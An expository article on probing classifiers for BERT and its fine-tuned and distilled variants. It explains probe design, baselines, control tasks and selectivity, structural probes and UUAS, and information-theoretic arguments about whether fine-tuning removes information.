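# Probing fine-tuned and distilled BERT models for linguistic information

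## What is probed, and what question the probe is asked

Probing tests what linguistic information a neural language model's internal vectors contain. A researcher runs sentences through a trained model, records the vector it computes for each word, and trains a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the word from that vector alone, such as whether the word is a noun. The language model does not change. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on static word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. A few years later, researchers were usually probing BERT, a model whose vectors depend on the whole sentence.

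People who use BERT in a product usually train it further on their own task, compress it into a smaller model, or both. Probing the model before and after these changes gives two scores, but any difference between them is hard to interpret.

### BERT-base

BERT is a text encoder from Google. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two sizes of the model. BERT-base has 12 layers and 110 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and BERT-large has 24 layers and 340 million parameters.

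Text enters the model as tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word splits into several. Each token starts as a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of three learned vectors: one for the word piece, one for its position, and one for which of two input sentences it belongs to. Each layer recomputes every token's vector by mixing in information from the tokens on both sides. The vector a layer produces for a token is called a hidden state. With 12 layers, a ten-token sentence yields 120 hidden states, plus the ten input vectors, which probing papers call layer 0. The word "bank" has the same word-piece vector at layer 0 in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, but from layer 1 upwards its hidden states can differ.

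Devlin and colleagues also put a special token, CLS, which stands for no word, at the front of every input. When the task is to classify a sentence, the token's final hidden state serves as a summary of the whole input. They warn in a footnote that this vector is not a meaningful sentence representation until the model is fine-tuned. This matters when comparing probe results before and after fine-tuning, because pre-training did not shape the original BERT's CLS vector to represent a sentence.

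Pre-training uses only raw text, about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. In the main task, the training program picks 15% of the tokens at random. It replaces 80% of these with a mask symbol and 10% with random tokens, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The model must then predict each original token from the final hidden state at its position. The program doesn't mask all the picked tokens because the mask symbol never appears when the model is later used. In the second task, the model must predict from the CLS vector whether the second of two passages followed the first in the source text. Neither task uses part-of-speech tags or parse trees, so any grammatical information in the hidden states is a by-product of training on these tasks.

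### Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning is further training on labelled data for one task. The engineer adds a task head, an output layer that turns hidden states into the labels the task needs, and trains head and encoder together. For a sentence classifier with two labels, the head is a matrix of 2 by 768 weights, which adds only 1,536 weights to the existing 110 million, but training can also change all of the existing ones. Devlin and colleagues made three passes over the training data for each task in GLUE, a benchmark of nine language-understanding datasets. They report that all of their results can be reproduced in at most an hour each on a single Cloud TPU, one of Google's machine-learning processors. The fine-tuning objective does not reward the encoder for keeping information that the task does not need.

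Distillation trains a smaller student model to reproduce the behaviour of a larger teacher. The best-known student of BERT is DistilBERT, introduced by Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*. They kept BERT-base's general design but halved the number of layers, initialised the student with every second layer of the teacher, and trained it on the teacher's output probabilities and other signals. The student has 66 million parameters, runs about 60% faster, and averages 77.0 on GLUE against the teacher's 79.5, hence the often-repeated figure that it retains 97% of BERT's performance. The drop is larger on CoLA, the GLUE task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, where the student scores 51.3 against the teacher's 56.3, or about 91%. These scores don't show which grammatical information the student's hidden states lack, and probing is one way to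 investigate this.

### The linguistic properties

Five properties come up repeatedly in the BERT literature. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) includes all five in its suite of probing tasks and explains one of them with the sentence "Mary pushed John". A longer version, "Mary pushed John because he had insulted her", shows all five.

| Property | What receives a label | In the example |
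|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | a single word | "pushed" is a verb |
| Constituents | a phrase | "had insulted her" is a verb phrase |
| Dependencies | a word and the word it depends on | "John" is the direct object of "pushed" |
| Semantic roles | a predicate and one of its arguments | "Mary" is the one who does the pushing |
| Coreference | two mentions | "he" and "John" are the same person |

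Dependencies and semantic roles are easy to confuse. When "Mary pushed John" becomes "John was pushed by Mary", John's dependency label changes from object to subject, but his semantic role stays the same because he is still the one being pushed.

### One experiment from start to finish

In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) probed BERT-base for parts of speech, among many other things. Their part-of-speech data came from the Penn Treebank, an English corpus in which every word is tagged.

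The first step is to freeze BERT so that its parameters no longer change. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) explains that if the encoder could still train, its hidden states would change to suit the probing task, and the score would describe the changed model instead of the one under study.

The experimenter then runs each sentence through BERT once and stores the hidden states. Where BERT had split a word into several pieces, Liu and colleagues kept the vector of the last piece. This produces a long list of pairs for each layer, each made up of a vector of 768 numbers and a tag.

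Then the experimenter trains the probe on those pairs. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe, the simplest type in use. It multiplies the hidden state *h* by a matrix *W* with one row per tag, and predicts the tag with the highest score. The Penn Treebank has about 45 tags, so *W* has about 35,000 entries, which makes the probe very small compared with BERT. They trained it for up to 50 passes over the training data, stopping early after three passes without improvement.

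Last, the experimenter scores the probe on sentences it was not trained on. With layer 0 as input, the probe labelled 89.99% of words correctly. Accuracy rose to 93.80% at layer 1, peaked at 96.95% at layer 6, and fell to 96.09% at layer 12. A linear probe on GloVe vectors, a standard set of static embeddings, reached 90.49%.

A probe can score 90% on part-of-speech tagging without any context, because most English words nearly always have the same tag. BERT's layers raise the score to 97%, which removes about 70% of the errors. The gains are larger for some other properties. Tenney and colleagues, using a somewhat larger probe and F1 (a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall), found that BERT-base raised part of speech from 88.4 with word embeddings alone to 96.7, constituents from 68.4 to 86.7, and coreference from 74.9 to 90.2.

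In Belinkov's formal description, a model *f* turns an input *x* into an output, and *f*ₗ(*x*) is its representation of *x* at layer *l*. The probe *g* maps *f*ₗ(*x*) to a property *z*. The resulting score depends on the model, the model's training data, the probe, and the probe's training and test data. Attributing a change in score to fine-tuning therefore requires holding the probe and its data fixed.

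The method has hardly changed since 2019. Gorzoni, Pannitto and Masini (2026), in *'Layer su Layer'*, applied it to an Italian pattern that repeats a noun around a preposition, like English "layer upon layer". They trained a logistic-regression probe (again a linear classifier) on each layer of four frozen BERT-family models to separate 1,281 real instances from 989 lookalikes, using 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. The probes did well, but static embeddings also scored far above chance, and the BERT-family vectors overtook them only in the middle to late layers.

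### Reading a high score and a low one

Researchers usually infer from a high score that the vector encodes the property. Liu and colleagues consider this conclusion reasonable if a simple model can predict the property from the vector alone. The model needs to be simple because a large enough classifier might learn to predict the property from the identity of the words, and its success would then be little evidence about BERT. A high score also does not show that BERT uses the property. As Tenney and colleagues write in their paper on the NLP pipeline, observing a pattern "does not tell us how it is used".

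A low probing score is harder to interpret. Early authors often took it to mean that the information was absent. Belinkov quotes one group as saying that low accuracy suggests the hidden state does not represent the information, and another that first said the same, then corrected this to "not encoded in a useful way". Liu and colleagues distinguish two explanations. Either the vector contains neither the information nor anything correlated with it, or it contains the information but the probe lacks the capacity to extract it.

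They also tried to tell the two apart on tasks where their linear probe had done badly, using ELMo, a predecessor of BERT built on recurrent networks. On one of these tasks, detecting grammatical errors, the linear probe scored 29.37. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, which also used only one word's vector at a time, scored 47.45. A probe that could also use the vectors of preceding words scored only slightly higher, at 48.90. So most of what the linear probe had missed was in the word's own vector, in a form that a linear map could not extract.

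Another task was to name the phrase three levels above a word in the parse tree. The linear probe scored 67.50, a probe with a hidden layer scored 78.80, and one with access to preceding words scored 84.96. The last gain came from outside the word's own vector, and Liu and colleagues concluded that ELMo's vectors do not capture the necessary information. That seems right for part of the shortfall. But the hidden layer alone recovered eleven points, apparently from information that was in the vector but that the linear probe could not extract, so a single low score can have both causes.

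The error-detection results also show that a higher score on the same probe doesn't necessarily mean a model encodes more information about grammatical errors. With a linear probe, BERT-base scored 43.30 at its best layer, 14 points above ELMo. But ELMo's vectors scored 47.45 with the larger probe, so they held at least enough information to match BERT's linear score. Some or all of the 14-point gap may therefore come from how the two models arrange the information. Liu and colleagues ran the larger probes only on ELMo, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gap this explains.

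The same ambiguity arises when the two models are BERT before and after fine-tuning. Suppose a linear probe's score for dependencies drops by seven points at layer 12. If the information has gone from that layer, no task head on top of the layer can recover it. If fine-tuning has only rearranged the information, a different head or a little more training might recover it easily. The drop is compatible with both cases, but an engineer who wants to reuse the fine-tuned encoder for a second task would act differently in each.

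### What the literature reports

The broadest count of this work is *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a systematic review of research on syntactic knowledge in transformer language models. It covers 337 articles and 3,074 results up to 31 July 2025. BERT accounts for 30% of the results, or 58% with its variants included. Of the articles, 69% test only English.

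Of the articles, 147 use probing, and 85% of those report recovering syntactic information from the model. Graichen and colleagues note that publication bias may have inflated this figure, since papers whose probes find nothing are harder to publish. The success rate is also much the same for every syntactic phenomenon, whereas tests of the models' behaviour show clear differences between easy phenomena and hard ones. A probe's success is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles a phenomenon.

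For 56 studies, the reviewers could also record where in the model probing worked best, which was most often in the middle layers. This fits the part-of-speech peak at layer 6 of 12. Most studies describe the information as stronger in the middle layers, but not confined to them. The peak also depends on the property being probed. Tenney and colleagues found a regular order from lower to higher layers: parts of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference.

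Probing has since become less common. Graichen and colleagues counted 27 probing studies of bidirectional models, such as BERT, in 2022 and only 11 in 2023, and they link the fall to Belinkov's critique. The critique probably contributed, but it had been circulating since early 2021, and the field was also changing in other ways. Research on syntax in language models peaked in 2022, and researchers were moving from BERT to GPT-type models, which read text from left to right and which they have seldom studied with probes alone. As a result, most of the evidence about BERT dates from before 2023, and much of it from before the better methods for interpreting low probe scores were in general use.

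## Building a probe: property, classifier and baselines

For their part-of-speech experiment, Liu and colleagues had to choose a corpus, which layers to probe, how to treat words that BERT splits, a classifier, and the scores to compare the result with. Each choice can change a score by several points, so anyone comparing two models needs to know which choices could produce a difference by themselves.

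### The property and its corpus

How well a probe can test for a property depends on the corpus that supplies the labels. The part of the Penn Treebank that probing papers use is mostly newspaper text and has about 40,000 training sentences with tags and parse trees. Tenney and colleagues took five of their eight properties, including parts of speech, from OntoNotes, a larger corpus with 116,000 training sentences. OntoNotes has no dependency labels, so they took those from the English Web Treebank, which has about 13,000 training sentences from the web. Their part-of-speech probe therefore had ten times as many training labels as their dependency probe, and a different kind of text, so a lower score for dependencies doesn't mean that BERT encodes less about them.

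Linguists also disagree about what the correct tree is. In "sat on the mat", the Universal Dependencies scheme links "sat" to "mat" and "mat" to "on". A rival scheme, SUD, links "sat" to "on" and "on" to "mat". *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a comparison in which probes on BERT and ELMo scored higher with Universal Dependencies than with SUD in most languages.

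Engineers rarely have hand-drawn trees for their own text, so they run a parser and use its output as labels. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) also did this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, training probes for 32 models on Penn Treebank sentences that they had parsed with the software package Stanza. The probe may learn the parser's mistakes. If the parser gets 8% of the links wrong, a probe that recovered every true link would score only 92%, and one that reproduced some of the parser's mistakes could score higher. The test labels contain the same mistakes, so the problem can't be detected from the test score alone. It can be detected by correcting the labels on a few hundred test sentences by hand and scoring the probe against both versions.

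### Layers and word pieces

Researchers usually train a separate probe on each layer, which for BERT-base means 13 probes including layer 0. If a study needs a single figure, the experimenter should pick the best layer on development data, a portion set aside for such decisions, because picking it on the test data inflates the result.

Labels apply to whole words, but BERT produces vectors for word pieces, so a probe needs a way to get one vector per word. Liu and colleagues used the vector of the last piece. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, averaged the vectors of all the pieces and therefore described their scores as a lower bound for BERT. Averaging is still common. For example, *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) uses it in an almost unchanged version of Hewitt and Manning's method.

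Sometimes a treebank's word boundary falls inside one of BERT's tokens. The Penn Treebank divides "don't" into "do" and "n't", while BERT's tokenizer divides it into "don", an apostrophe and "t". In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) give BERT the sentence as normally written, work out which characters each token covers, and map those characters to the treebank's words. The vector for "n't" is a weighted average of the vectors for all three tokens. A simpler method is to give BERT the treebank's words separated by spaces, but text like "do n't" is unlike what BERT saw in pre-training.

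### Linear and multi-layer classifiers

A function called softmax turns the linear probe's scores, one per label, into probabilities:

p = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

A multi-layer probe, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), puts a hidden layer in between:

p = softmax(*W*₂ · ReLU(*W*₁*h*))

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Without it, the two matrices would be equivalent to one and the probe would be linear. ReLU lets the probe learn that one feature matters only when another is present. With 45 tags and 1,000 hidden units, this probe has about 813,000 weights on BERT-base, compared with about 35,000 for the linear probe.

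An MLP probe's extra capacity can hurt. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) compared the tagging errors of linear and MLP probes on ELMo. The MLP was better at separating nouns from adjectives before another noun. But it often tagged "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, though the treebank tags it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP had combined two signals, "looks plural" and "is a proper name", into a category that ELMo might not represent for that word.

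### Edge probes

Many linguistic properties belong to phrases or pairs of words, and Tenney and colleagues designed the edge probe so that one classifier could handle them all. To test which role "Mary" plays in "Mary pushed John", for example, the experimenter supplies the spans "pushed" and "Mary". The probe reduces each vector in the spans from 768 numbers to 256, using a different matrix for each span so that it can extract different features from the verb and its argument. It then averages the vectors within each span using learned weights, joins the two averages, and passes the result through a two-layer MLP, which outputs a separate yes-or-no probability for each label.

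The probe receives only the vectors inside the spans. In "Mary was pushed by John", the spans are again "Mary" and "pushed", in the same order, but Mary's role is different. A probe that gets both sentences right must use information that the encoder has moved into those two words' vectors.

The experimenter gives an edge probe the correct spans, so the probe only has to label the link between them, not find it. In this setting, BERT-base reaches an F1 of 95.1 on dependencies, and its word embeddings alone reach 80.1. A classifier can guess that "small" modifies "cat" without seeing the sentence.

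Tenney and colleagues also let the probe combine BERT's layers by learning one weight per layer and taking the weighted sum of the layers' vectors. For constituents, this raised BERT-base's score to 86.7, from 83.7 when the probe used the top layer concatenated with the word embeddings. Researchers then began to use the weights to locate properties, taking a large weight on layer 4 to mean that the property is encoded in layer 4.

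*Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) shows why this can go wrong. A layer's contribution to the mix depends on both its weight and the length of its vectors. If layer 0's vectors have length 1 and layer 6's have length 10, layer 0 needs ten times the weight to contribute equally. Fayyaz and colleagues measured vector lengths in BERT and in XLNet, a related model with a different training objective, and found that XLNet's embedding layer has far shorter vectors than its other layers. An earlier study had found large weights on that layer and concluded that XLNet relies heavily on its embeddings for coreference. Fayyaz and colleagues argue that the large weights only compensated for the short vectors.

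BERT's vectors have similar lengths at every layer, so differences in length distort its mixing weights less. They could still affect the order that Tenney, Das and Pavlick reported across BERT's layers, from parts of speech up to coreference, because that order is based partly on mixing weights. The problem could matter more after fine-tuning, which can change the lengths, so the weights might shift even though the information has stayed in the same layers. Training a separate probe for each layer avoids the problem, and rescaling every layer's vectors to the same length before mixing reduces it.

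### Structural probes

Hewitt and Manning asked the harder question of whether a probe can recover the whole parse tree from the hidden states, without any hint about which words belong together. Their structural probe represents the tree by the distance between each pair of words, which is the number of links on the path between them. The sentence "The dog chased a small cat" has five links: the-dog, dog-chased, chased-cat, cat-a and cat-small. "Dog" and "cat" are two links apart, and "the" and "small" are four apart.

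The probe is a single matrix *B*. It maps hidden states to a new space, where the squared distance between words *i* and *j* should equal their tree distance:

d(i,j) = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

In words: subtract one hidden state from the other, multiply the difference by *B*, square each number in the result and add them up. Writing t(i,j) for the true tree distance and |s| for the number of words in sentence *s*, training looks for the *B* that minimises

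Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢⱼ | t(i,j) − d(i,j) |

The loss is the average error over all pairs of words in each sentence, summed over sentences. Dividing by |s|² stops long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating the sum.

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones but did not settle why. Part of the reason is geometric. In the example, "chased", "a" and "small" are each one link from "cat" and two links from each other. With plain distances, "cat" would have to lie exactly halfway between "chased" and "a", and also halfway between "chased" and "small", which would put "a" and "small" at the same point. Squared distances can match the tree exactly. If each link has its own dimension, and crossing the link moves one unit along it, then two words four links apart differ by one unit in each of four dimensions, so their squared distance is four.

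To turn predicted distances into a tree, the experimenter computes a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One method is to link the closest pair first, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop. Suppose a probe gives these distances for the example, with all other pairs further apart:

| Pair | Predicted distance | Result |
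|---|---|---|
| small-cat | 0.8 | linked, correct |
| the-dog | 0.9 | linked, correct |
| dog-chased | 1.1 | linked, correct |
| a-cat | 1.2 | linked, correct |
| chased-a | 1.4 | linked, wrong |
| chased-cat | 1.6 | skipped, would close a loop |

The tree contains four of the five true links, or 80%. This percentage is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS). It ignores the direction and grammatical label of each link, and papers normally exclude punctuation when calculating it.

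A method with no access to BERT can do surprisingly well on UUAS. In "the dog chased a small cat", linking each word to the next gives the-dog, dog-chased, chased-a, a-small and small-cat. Three of these five links are correct, so the chain scores 60% without any grammatical knowledge. On the Penn Treebank it scores 48.9%, so a UUAS of 55 there is a poor result. The chain's score depends on the text, so a study on a new corpus has to recompute it.

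Hewitt and Manning compared BERT and ELMo with the chain and with three sets of simpler vectors.

| Source of the tree | UUAS | What a clearly higher score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo's word embeddings, no context | 26.8 | The words alone are enough |
| Chain of neighbours | 48.9 | Word order alone is enough |
| Average of the sentence's word embeddings, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7 | A blurred record of nearby words is enough |
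| Word embeddings passed through an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | Mixing words together is enough, without learned weights |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | |

The matrix *B* can be small. Scores stopped improving once the new space had 64 to 128 dimensions. Many later papers use 64, which gives *B* about 49,000 weights on BERT-base. A second probe of the same kind predicts each word's depth in the tree from the length of its mapped vector. With BERT-base, it found the root of the sentence 88% of the time.

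An average UUAS can hide systematic errors. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained structural probes on BERT-large and two newer models and found that the probes tend to link words that are close together. In a sentence like "The mouse by the cat moves", a probe tends to link "moves" to "cat" as well as to "mouse", though the BERT-large probe made this mistake somewhat less often. Most links in the training data join adjacent words, which may have caused this bias. Even so, the probes did far better than a baseline based on word order.

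Vigneaux and colleagues scored BERT-base separately on each of 42 grammatical relations. Probes recovered the link between a passive verb and its auxiliary very well, but the link between a main verb and the verb of a "because" clause badly. Three quantities explained 74% of the variation between relations: the typical distance between the two words, the spread of those distances, and the diversity of the words that head the relation. They trained only one probe per layer, so they can't say how much the scores would vary between training runs. Comparisons of two models should break UUAS down by relation or by distance, because an average dominated by short links can hide a large loss on a few long-distance relations.

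### Word embeddings and untrained encoders

A word-embedding baseline trains the same probe on vectors that carry no context. If the probe does no better on BERT's hidden states, it may just be learning each word's usual label. BERT's layer 0 contains position vectors as well as word-piece vectors, so a words-only baseline should use the word-piece vectors alone, as Tenney and colleagues did.

Another baseline, tested against ELMo, used a small network to combine each word's embedding with those of its two immediate neighbours. It closed 72% of the performance gap between word embeddings and full ELMo, and adding two more neighbours raised this to 79%. Much of ELMo's apparent knowledge of sentence structure is therefore information about nearby words.

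An untrained encoder has the same architecture as the model under study but random weights. It still mixes information between words, so a probe on top of it can pick up cues from the context. Tenney and colleagues gave ELMo random weights above its embedding layer and found that the learned weights accounted for just over 70% of ELMo's gain over word embeddings, and the random network for the rest. For BERT, the proper baseline is a randomly initialised BERT. The 59.8 in the table comes from a recurrent network, and Hewitt and Manning did not run the transformer version. Anyone who builds this baseline must also decide whether to randomise the word embeddings. Keeping the trained ones isolates what the upper layers learned, while randomising everything also removes what the model learned about individual words in pre-training.

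Some studies use random vectors in place of a random encoder. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) probes BERT for aspects of storytelling such as time and character, and compares the result with a probe trained on noise of the same dimensions and variance. This is a much weaker test than a random encoder because the noise contains no information about the word it stands for. A probe trained on it can do no better than guessing on new examples, so almost any real word vectors would outperform it.

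### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much of a score comes from the probe's own ability to memorise, which neither baseline shows. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, keeping each tag about as common as in the real data. If "dog" was assigned the preposition tag, it had that tag wherever it occurred. They then trained the same probe on the relabelled corpus. The new labels follow no linguistic pattern, so the probe can succeed only by identifying each word from its vector and memorising its tag. For dependencies, they randomly assigned each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

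Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. These are Hewitt and Liang's figures for ELMo's first layer, without any measures to limit the probes. In the dependency task, the probe has to pick the word that another word depends on. The simplest probe for this is bilinear, which means it multiplies the two words' vectors through one matrix.

| Task | Probe | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
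|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependencies | bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependencies | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependencies | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

(The running text of the paper gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but its table shows that this figure belongs to a version trained with dropout, which switches off random inputs during training.)

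The choice between a linear probe and an MLP matters even though their accuracies on parts of speech are almost equal, because an MLP can learn random tags nearly as well as real ones. High accuracy on this control task as well as on the real task shows that a probe is memorising. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal.

Hewitt and Liang then looked for ways to make the probes more selective. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 did help, lowering control accuracy from 92.8 to 80.6 but tagging accuracy only from 97.3 to 97.2. Penalising large weights and using fewer training sentences could also help, but using fewer sentences made the dependency probes much less accurate.

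Selectivity also changed Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers. A linear probe for parts of speech scored higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The probe scored 96.3 on an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's word embeddings, almost as high as on the second layer, but with a selectivity of only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang attribute these differences to probes using word identity as a shortcut, since it is easier to read from the first layer and the untrained one.

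*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as the standard check on a probe, and *Where meaning lives* (2026) uses selectivity as its main measure for comparing layers. The survey's claim that high selectivity indicates a representation that "genuinely encodes the target property" is true only in a limited sense. The untrained layer had a selectivity of 20.6 even though it had learned nothing about context. Whatever it encoded about parts of speech came from the word embeddings underneath.

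Some papers also object to the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb in real English but always has the same tag in the control task. The best possible solver therefore only memorises each word's tag, and the task is not much like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that prompts a language model to produce the label itself. The method scored 74.48% on the control task, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that control accuracy measures the probe alone.

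In Hewitt and Liang's results, the same linear probe scored about 76% on the control task with the untrained layer and about 65% with ELMo's second layer, so control accuracy depends on the vectors as well as on the probe. Suppose fine-tuning makes individual words harder to identify, and control accuracy drops from 70% to 60% while part-of-speech tagging accuracy drops from 96% to 95%. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, rises from 26 to 35 points even though the probe tags slightly worse. A study should therefore report both accuracies, not just the difference.

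### Words shared between training and test data

Even when a corpus is split by sentence, most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe can tag many of them correctly by memorising pairs such as "walk → verb". If a probe relies on this, its score drops when the experimenter counts only words that are absent from the training data, or only words like "walk" that can take more than one tag. Word embeddings do well on the full test set for the same reason.

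Structural probes also rely partly on which words tend to occur together, and this raises their UUAS scores on ordinary text. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) trains probes on ordinary text and tests them on "Jabberwocky" sentences, which are grammatical but meaningless. Performance fell for all three models, including BERT, and one of the two probe types lost an average of 15.4 UUAS points. The probes still beat the baselines in most cases.

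Splitting the data by word, so that no test word occurs in training, makes the control task useless, because the random tag of an unseen word can't be predicted. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) shows this effect on probes that predict the frequency statistics of short word sequences, with different sequences in training and test. The share of variance explained on the control task was below zero throughout, so selectivity exceeded the real score. The same paper finds negative selectivity for the length and depth of dependencies. These depend much more on the sentence than on the word, so random labels tied to words were easier to learn than the true ones. Negative selectivity on such a property doesn't mean that the model lacks it. Here selectivity rose steadily as the model trained, although it never reached zero.

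### Choosing between simple and powerful probes

Researchers have argued about how powerful a probe should be since the first probing papers. Those who favour simple probes want the score to reflect what the model has learned, and a very powerful syntactic probe is hard to distinguish from a parser. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* says the two differ mainly in the researcher's intent.

Supporters of non-linear probes reply that a model need not store information in a linear form. In the table above, the MLPs were three to five points more accurate on dependencies than the bilinear probe. Some of that gain remained when Hewitt and Liang constrained the probes, so they concluded that ELMo holds some information about trees that a bilinear probe can't extract. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) extends Hewitt and Manning's method for this reason. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic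 Structure* goes further and argues for using the most powerful probe available, for reasons the next section explains.

The right probe for comparing two versions of BERT depends on the purpose. If the frozen encoder will feed a simple task head, a linear probe's score is the relevant one, because that probe most closely imitates the head. A linear probe can't determine whether fine-tuning has destroyed the information, but a larger probe comes closer. Running both takes little extra time, because the slow step is computing the hidden states, and the experimenter does that only once. For part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe and an MLP with about 10 hidden units are a reasonable pair. For dependencies, Hewitt and Liang needed about 50 hidden units.

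The experimenter should choose the probe's settings before looking at the fine-tuned model, and rescale both models' hidden states to the same range. Without rescaling, a penalty on large weights has more effect on the model with smaller hidden-state values, because its probe needs larger weights to produce the same output.

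## Information that is present and information that is easy to decode

A fall in a probe's score could mean that fine-tuning has removed information or only rearranged it. By information theory's exact definition of the information in a vector, fine-tuning probably destroys none. To compare two versions of BERT, researchers therefore need a narrower definition that counts only the information a given kind of probe can extract.

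### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a property T takes the value t with probability p(t), its entropy is

H(T) = −Σₜ p(t) log₂ p(t)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and 16 equally common tags would have 4 bits. In real English some tags are much more common than others, and *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* puts the entropy of a set of 16 part-of-speech tags at 3.61 bits per word. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the hidden state R. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

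I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly for BERT, because that would require the true probability of every tag given every possible hidden state. A probe provides an estimate. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability that the probe gives to the correct tag. This average equals H(T | R) plus a penalty for the difference between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. The penalty is never negative, so apart from sampling error

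I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy of the probe

For each estimate, the paper trained 50 deep MLP probes on multilingual BERT and kept the one that did best on validation data. The best English probe had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so the hidden states contain at least 3.61 − 0.23 = 3.38 bits about the tag. A weaker probe with a cross-entropy of 0.50 bits would give a valid but less informative lower bound of 3.11 bits. The paper concludes that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex. It also rejects the worry that a powerful probe might "just learn the task", because a probe can only predict tags correctly on new sentences by using information in the vectors.

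### Why fine-tuning may destroy nothing

The data-processing inequality is a theorem about any function *f* applied to some data S:

I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

BERT computes its hidden states from the sentence alone, so no layer can contain more information about a linguistic property than the sentence does. Anyone who can predict the property from a hidden state can also predict it from the sentence by running BERT first.

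The two sides are equal if the function is reversible, meaning that no two sentences produce the same hidden state. Each hidden state then identifies its sentence, so an unlimited predictor could recover the sentence and make its prediction from that. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* assumes that BERT is reversible in this sense, even for the vector of a single token, on the grounds that there are countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so an exact coincidence is infinitely unlikely.

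Fine-tuning replaces one such function with another. If both are reversible, the hidden states before and after contain exactly as much information about part of speech as the sentence does, even if the probe's accuracy falls from 95% to 60%. The same is true of every layer from 1 to 12, of a distilled student, and of a BERT with random weights. (Layer 0 is an exception, because a token's vector there doesn't depend on the other words.) The paper accepts this consequence and says that a perfect probe "provides insights about language and not about the actual representations".

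Information can still disappear before the encoder runs. The uncased version of BERT lowercases its input, so "Polish" and "polish" become the same token. If the rest of the sentence doesn't show which word the writer meant, no layer can recover the distinction.

### Whether BERT is reversible

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. In 2025, two groups proved that transformers are injective under certain conditions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer with random weights is injective at every layer with probability one. The proof doesn't cover training, so it doesn't show whether a pre-trained or fine-tuned BERT is injective.

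Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, extended the result to trained models. For two different prompts, they treat the squared distance between the final hidden states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the prompts different final states, for example by making an attention head copy the first token where the prompts differ. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore have probability zero of producing a collision, in which both prompts have the same final state. They then show that this probability is still zero after training by gradient descent.

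They also looked for collisions in six existing language models. They compared the last-token hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical. Reducing the precision of the weights to 8 or 4 bits produced no collisions either.

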